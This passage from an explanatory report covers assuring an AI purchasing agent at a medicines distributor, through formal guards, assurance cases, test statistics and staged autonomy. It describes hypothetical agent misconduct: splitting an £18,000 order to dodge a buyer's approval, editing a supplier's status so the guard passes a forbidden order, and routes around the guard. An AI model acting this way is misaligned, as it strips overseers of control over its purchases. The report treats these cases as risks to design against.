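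Newer language models do much better on an easier task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, and each got between 92% and 96% right. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the model of the operation supplied with them. Each language model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45 instead of reporting the problem.

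The 25% and 95% accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that accuracy improved. Zuo and colleagues asked for the starting situation as well as the goal, while Balyo and colleagues asked only for the goal and supplied an expert's description of the possible actions. Balyo and colleagues left out the starting situation because, in their early trials, accuracy fell significantly when the prompt included a long description of it. The description for a warehouse with thousands of pallets would be very long. They also counted an objection as correct without checking the reason for it, and they work for a company that develops planning technology.

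There is little evidence from logistics. Zuo and colleagues used three simple planning domains, including one about stacking blocks. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) includes depot and logistics problems, but it compares only their structure because the benchmark's test of whether two problems mean the same thing doesn't support them.

How much these errors matter depends on how often the distributor needs a new translation. If it writes 20 permanent rules and each translation has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. But staff only have to check these rules once, and they can test them on past incidents and deliberately broken models. At the same accuracy, a system that translates a new problem for each of 1,000 daily orders would make about 50 mistakes a day, and nobody could review all 1,000 translations so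 carefully. The solver design avoids most of this risk if the model only fills in a few numbers on a fixed form.

Dantas and colleagues report that asking the user about unclear requirements reduces errors, as does breaking long requirements into parts. They found no study with an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. To check a safety rule, the distributor should show its quality staff some shipments that the formal version would allow and some it would block, since the staff can judge these examples without reading logic.

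### Can a world model capture a real supply chain?

Even a perfect translation helps only if the world model resembles the world. In the thesis, Dalrymple set out to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world, but supply chains offer plenty of support for that claim. Much of what planners know is unwritten, as ARIA's interviewers found, and suppliers may refuse to share their data. The reroute model above includes roads, queues and packaging but not customs inspections, so the vaccines can spoil if an officer opens the boxes, even though every proof is correct.

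One reply is to choose a narrow problem. Dalrymple's thesis focuses on areas that experts understand and can measure, where the difficulty comes mainly from the number of interacting parts. A single refrigerated shipment over the next 36 hours fits this description reasonably well, and better than supply chains as a whole, for which much of the necessary data is missing.

The more a model covers, the more it depends on probabilities that nobody can check. The ARIA SgAI Notebook argues that verification is most valuable when a supplier failure, a port closure and a surge in demand happen together, since past data can't include every such combination. A verifier can examine combinations that have never occurred, but the probability it calculates for them depends on how the model relates the events. Suppose each of these three events has a 1% chance in a given month. If the model treats them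 as independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. If a pandemic would cause all three and has a 0.1% chance of starting that month, the true chance is at least one in 1,000.

Another reply is to monitor whether conditions still match the model. In the reroute model, 2% of queues last more than 18 hours. If five of the last 20 did, either the model is wrong or something with a chance of about one in 26,000 has happened, assuming queues are independent. The monitor can then switch to a backup plan, such as sending every lorry to a cold store. It can sometimes catch events that nobody modelled, such as a customs inspection, which would show up as a rise in temperature. However, it reacts only after something has gone wrong, and the backup works only while a cold store is still within reach.

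The programme also calls for models that can represent ignorance by giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number. An action would then pass only if the worst probability in the range met the limit. Suppose the 0.02% risk for the cold store comes from two packaging failures in 10,000 shipments. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below 0.063%, so the action still passes. If the distributor had records of only 2,000 shipments, the upper bound would be 0.15% even with no failures, and the verifier would have to reject the cold store.

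This caution makes the guarantee more believable, but it can leave the controller with no permitted action. The guard can block a purchase order without having to choose another action, but a lorry full of vaccines still has to be sent somewhere. The specification needs a rule for this case, such as choosing the action with the lowest worst-case risk and calling a person at once. The distributor should also count how often the rule applies, because the 0.1% limit doesn't cover those shipments.

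## Building the case for a generative purchasing agent

The distributor now has a guard for its purchasing agent, limits on total orders, and test results. Someone still has to decide whether these are enough to let the agent buy on its own. As with the insulin store, an assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that someone else can check it.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains why a checklist is a poor substitute for an assurance case. An auditor can check whether a company has produced every document that a safety standard requires, but the reasoning for why those documents add up to a safe system stays implicit. It rests on assumptions made by the standard's writers, such as that safety functions are fairly simple. A program that reads emails from strangers isn't simple, so the distributor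 has to write out its own reasoning. Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal in a workshop with industry experts and accident insurers. Such a discussion can show whether experts find the idea workable, but not whether companies with assurance cases have fewer accidents.

### Permitted uses and the top claim

The case starts with what the agent may do:

- It may order gloves, syringes and common medicines from suppliers on the quality team's list, at contract prices.
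- It may read suppliers' emails and the distributor's records, but not change the records.
- A buyer must approve any order above the guard's existing limits (£10,000 an order and £15,000 per supplier in 24 hours).
- It may not buy insulin, vaccines or anything else that patients can't go without for a few days. It also may not release batches, pay invoices or agree to new terms.

The old reorder program keeps ordering the insulin, which it does well enough.

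According to Adler and Klaes, the top claim depends on who makes it. A component supplier makes a claim about the component, a manufacturer about the intended use of the whole system, and an operating company about its own actual use. A vendor's claim that its agent is safe for purchasing therefore can't replace the distributor's own claim, which could have two parts:

1. Fewer than one forbidden order (one that breaks the purchasing rules) reaches a supplier in ten years.
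2. Fewer than one permitted order in 10,000 is badly wrong, meaning that two experienced buyers with the same information would have cancelled it.

The distributor then needs a set of smaller claims that together support the top one:

| Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's decision program follows the purchasing rules | Machine-checked proof | Proof |
| No order reaches a supplier except through the guard | Inspection of passwords and accounts, attempts to get round the guard | Testing |
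| The records are right when the guard needs them | Comparison with signed files, limits on who can edit | Testing and judgement |
| Fewer than one permitted order in 10,000 is badly wrong | 30,000 reviewed orders | Testing |
| Acceptable orders don't add up to harm | Limits on total stock and deliveries, replay of past months | Proof for the written limits, judgement for the rest |
| The rules cover what matters | Review by buyers and quality staff, past incidents | Judgement |
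| Staff can stop the agent and take over within an hour | Regular drills | Testing |

Formal proof supports only part of this table. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for an agent's whole task. Run-time checks give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. The reviewers also rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at their lowest level of certainty, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow areas. The distributor therefore can't take an error rate from the literature and has to measure its own.

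Adler and Klaes propose linking the cases for different components, so that one component's guarantee supplies another's assumption. For example, the proof about the guard assumes correct records, so the case for the record system has to establish that they are correct. Where no component can satisfy an assumption, the company must restrict how the system is used. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by body heat. Using one may require restricting what the workers wear. Similarly, if all the distributor's test emails were in English, the agent shouldn't deal with a supplier who writes in Polish.

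### Who accepts the remaining risk

A named person has to accept the remaining risk, and it shouldn't be the manager whose project depends on approval. At this distributor it could be the operations director, with a veto for the Responsible Person, who answers for compliance with the distribution rules.

The director needs to see the risk in figures. One bad order in 10,000 is about 37 a year. A buyer must approve any order above £10,000, so the distributor would spend at most about £370,000 a year on wrong goods. If the agent saves £5 on each order, as in the earlier example, it saves £1.8 million a year. The £10,000 limit caps what the distributor pays, but not the harm when a hospital runs out of something, which is why insulin is off the list.

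### How many clean orders are enough?

Suppose each order has the same chance p of being badly wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n orders are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To rule out a rate with 95% confidence, the distributor needs enough orders that an agent with that rate would get through them all without an error only 5% of the time:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3

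After n orders without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For a limit of one in 10,000, it gives the 30,000 failure-free orders mentioned earlier, or 30 days of ordering.

The test often fails agents that meet the limit. An agent that makes one bad order in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing the 30,000-order test. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The distributor could instead choose a longer test that tolerates one failure, but it has to choose in advance. The longer test takes about 47,000 orders because the bound after one failure is roughly 4.7/n. If the distributor starts with the short test and extends it only after a failure, an agent exactly at the limit passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

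Testing cannot practically establish the first part of the top claim. At 3.65 million orders every ten years, showing a rate below one failure in ten years would take about 11 million orders without a failure, or 30 years of orders.

### When 30,000 orders count for less

The calculation treats every order as a separate trial. Suppose the agent's mistakes depend entirely on the layout of a supplier's price list, so that it gets all of a supplier's orders right or all of them wrong. If the 30,000 orders came from 150 suppliers, the distributor has run 150 trials, and the bound is 3/150, or 2%. Each new supplier could have up to a 2% chance of being one whose orders the agent always gets wrong.

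Conditions also change. Suppose there is a shortage on one day in 50, and on those days the agent gets one order in 200 badly wrong but makes no other mistakes. That is five bad orders every 50 days, or one in 10,000 overall, so the agent should nearly always fail the test. But a 30-day test has about a 55% chance of containing no shortage, in which case the agent passes. The distributor can partly make up for this by simulating shortages. If the simulated emails resemble the real ones, 600 simulated orders without an error would rule out an error rate of one in 200 during shortages.

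Reviewers miss things too. If they notice only four bad orders in five, the distributor needs 37,500 apparently clean orders instead of 30,000.

The count also restarts with each new model. No model will stay in service for the 30 years the longer test would take, and suppliers, prices and products will change in that time.

### What the guard adds

Without testing for a decade, the distributor can support the claim that fewer than one forbidden order gets through every ten years. It can combine two modest figures, how often the agent proposes a forbidden order and how often the guard misses one. Suppose the agent proposes one a day, for example to a suspended supplier, and the guard checks the supplier's status before deciding. If the record wrongly shows "approved" in one read out of 10,000, and these errors are independent of the agent's, a forbidden order gets through about once every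 10,000 days, or 27 years.

The result holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose someone lets the agent update the supplier list to save the quality team work. A supplier that is still suspended emails to say its suspension is over. The agent accepts the claim, changes the supplier's status to "approved" and proposes an order. The guard reads "approved" and lets the order through. The errors are not independent here, because the same misunderstanding produced both the forbidden order and the false record that permitted it.

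If one forbidden proposal in ten comes about this way, a forbidden order gets through every ten days instead of every 27 years. An audit of the records might not reveal the problem, because the guard makes 1,000 reads a day and one false read every ten days is still an error rate of one in 10,000, the same as before.

The distributor needs to know how often the record is wrong *when the agent proposes a forbidden order*. It can't measure this directly, because at one such proposal a day, collecting 30,000 would take 82 years. The claim has to rest on the design. The agent's account must have no permission to edit the supplier list, and a clerk must check the agent's summary against the signed file before copying it into the list.

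Independence can fail even if the agent edits nothing. Suppose the quality team suspends 20 suppliers a year and enters each suspension in the list a day late, and the agent sends each supplier two orders a day. Forty forbidden orders then get through in a year, even though only about one in 10,000 reads of the list is wrong. Suspensions should therefore take effect in the list before anyone announces them.

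### From advice to bounded autonomy

The deployment path in ARIA's supply chain report ends with automated action "once trust is established". Its conditions for this step are formal objectives and risk tolerances, a world model that experts have checked, extensive stress tests, and a way for people to override and audit the system. The report also suggests widening use by the importance of the decisions, how much of the network they cover, and how much freedom the system has. It gives no numerical threshold for trust, so the thresholds here are only suggestions for this distributor.

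| Stage | What the agent does | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Proposes all 1,000 orders a day, while buyers place their own | 30,000 proposals, none badly wrong |
| Approval | Sends 100 orders a day, each after a buyer approves it | 3,000 proposals, none badly wrong, and reviewers who catch all 60 planted errors |
| Bounded autonomy | Places orders under £1,000 alone, for products with at least two weeks' stock | 30,000 more orders on the same model, none badly wrong, before each widening |

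The advice stage provides most of the statistical evidence for a manageable amount of work. Buyers are placing the orders anyway, so a program can compare their orders with the agent's proposals and flag those that differ. If one in ten differs, a second buyer spends five hours a day reviewing them, at three minutes each. The buyers shouldn't see the agent's proposal before they decide, or the two will agree too often. The comparison still misses mistakes that the buyer and the agent share.

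The approval stage tests how the agent handles a supplier's reply, which the advice stage can't do because advice never reaches a supplier. It also tests the reviewers, who may start to click "approve" without reading. If they catch all 60 planted errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5% on their miss rate, provided that real errors are no harder to spot. ARIA's interviewees described the opposite problem. When a system didn't show how it had reached a recommendation, people often repeated the whole analysis by hand, even if the system was rarely wrong. The approval screen should therefore show the stock, the contract price and the supplier's status, all taken directly from the records. It should also let the buyer change the quantity, because interviewees complained that they often couldn't edit what an AI system produced.

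In the last stage, the distributor should widen only one thing at a time. If it raises the limit to £5,000 and adds 50 suppliers in the same week, nobody will know which change caused the next bad order. If 500 orders a day fall within the first limits, each widening takes at least 60 days. An order counts as clean only after the goods have arrived and nobody has found a problem with them.

#### When to stop

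If even one forbidden order reaches a supplier, the agent should be stopped at once. The chance of such an order in the first year is under 4% if the guard calculation is right, so a failed assumption is the more likely explanation.

The distributor could return to the approval stage if the agent places two badly wrong but permitted orders within 30 days. At 1,000 orders a day, an agent with a true rate of one such order in 100,000 would trigger this rule by chance in about 4% of months. An agent at the limit of one in 10,000 would trigger it in 80% of months.

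Some events justify stopping the agent even if they cost the distributor nothing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit controls. An agent that splits an £18,000 order into small ones to avoid a buyer's approval arguably fits this definition, even if the distributor needed the gloves. The three US agencies recommend verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work. Their voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but the practices may also apply to companies that use them.

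Ordering must continue when the agent is stopped. If a buyer needs five minutes to place an order by hand, 1,000 orders a day take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. A distributor that has laid off its buyers will be tempted to keep a faulty agent running. Distributors should therefore keep a simple reorder program ready for routine products and enough buyers to order the rest.

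### After a model change

When the model changes, only part of the case needs repeating, and the table of claims helps to identify which part. The proof about the guard still holds because it makes no assumption about the model. The evidence about the records also holds, as long as the agent still can't edit them. The attempts to bypass the guard need repeating, since a more capable model may find a route that the old one never tried. The 30,000 orders no longer count as evidence because they came from the old model.

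The distributor can speed up the replacement test by replaying the latest 30,000 requests through the new model without sending anything. A program compares the results with the orders the distributor placed and found to be clean. If 2% differ, buyers have 600 orders to review, which takes 30 hours. Replay can't show how a supplier would have answered a different email, so the new model should then go through the approval stage before it gets the old model's limits.

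This requires the vendor's cooperation. The contract should fix the model version, require notice of any change and keep the old version available for, say, 60 days. If the vendor withdraws a model overnight, the agent goes back to only giving advice. The distributor should treat its own changes to the agent's instructions, tools or input data the same way, because these can also change what the agent orders.

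### Standards and certificates for agents

NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. A request for information earlier that year also focused on security. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, the request covered threats such as hijacking, ways to assess agents' security, and whether companies can monitor or constrain the environment agents work in. These security topics do not include whether an agent buys the right number of gloves.

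The most useful result for the distributor so far is the set of ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) published with three colleagues in late October. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it must not be able to alter the record of its actions. These tenets would have kept the purchasing agent from approving its own supplier.

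NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, and a practice guide is still to come. The tenets call for deterministic access decisions, which suits a guard with a proved decision program, but Biometric Update's summary doesn't mention a requirement for a proof. NIST doesn't sell certificates for agents, but it does have an interest in their use. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists wide adoption of agents among the initiative's aims.

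AIUC-1 is a certifiable standard for agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and the effect on society. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm authorised to work with the standard, explains that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a separate audit of the applicant's policies, processes and operational controls. Neither firm describes formal proofs.

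AIUC has a considerable interest in the result. It wrote the standard, tests the applicants, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors. It also helps applicants fix the gaps it finds, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), first published by Schellman. The company's business includes insurance for agents, which could work in the customer's favour, because an insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if the tests are too easy. The strength of that incentive depends on who bears the loss, and by AIUC's own account, other insurers offer the policy.

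Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC) *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that certification subjects a system to more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, and claims that the tests "proved the robustness" of ElevenLabs' voice agents. Even if a purchasing agent passed all 5,000, the result would not show how high or low its error rate would be on the distributor's orders, because the tests aren't a random sample of those orders. If they were, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one failure in 1,700 orders, or roughly four bad orders a week. AIUC instead models the tests on documented failures, such as invented facts and planted instructions, so they may be much harder than an ordinary order for syringes, and they may omit the mistake that this distributor's agent is most likely to make.

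Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American accountants' institute AICPA has partnered with AIUC on a certification that covers the business risks of AI systems and agents. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of its kind. Accounting firms already audit for AIUC-1, so the profession stands to gain from demand for certification.

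International and European standards provide part of what the distributor needs. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, which Adler and Klaes follow, defines the structure of an assurance case but can't supply the thresholds for this agent. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the company manages AI, not how well the agent orders. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing standards to support the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but ordinary purchasing isn't on the high-risk list.

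The distributor could still include an AIUC-1 certificate in its case, as evidence that the vendor's agent resisted known attacks on a certain date. The distributor should ask which model version AIUC tested, which tools the agent had and which tests it failed at first. If AIUC tested a voice agent that answers customers' questions, the result is weak evidence about a purchasing agent, even if the same model runs both.
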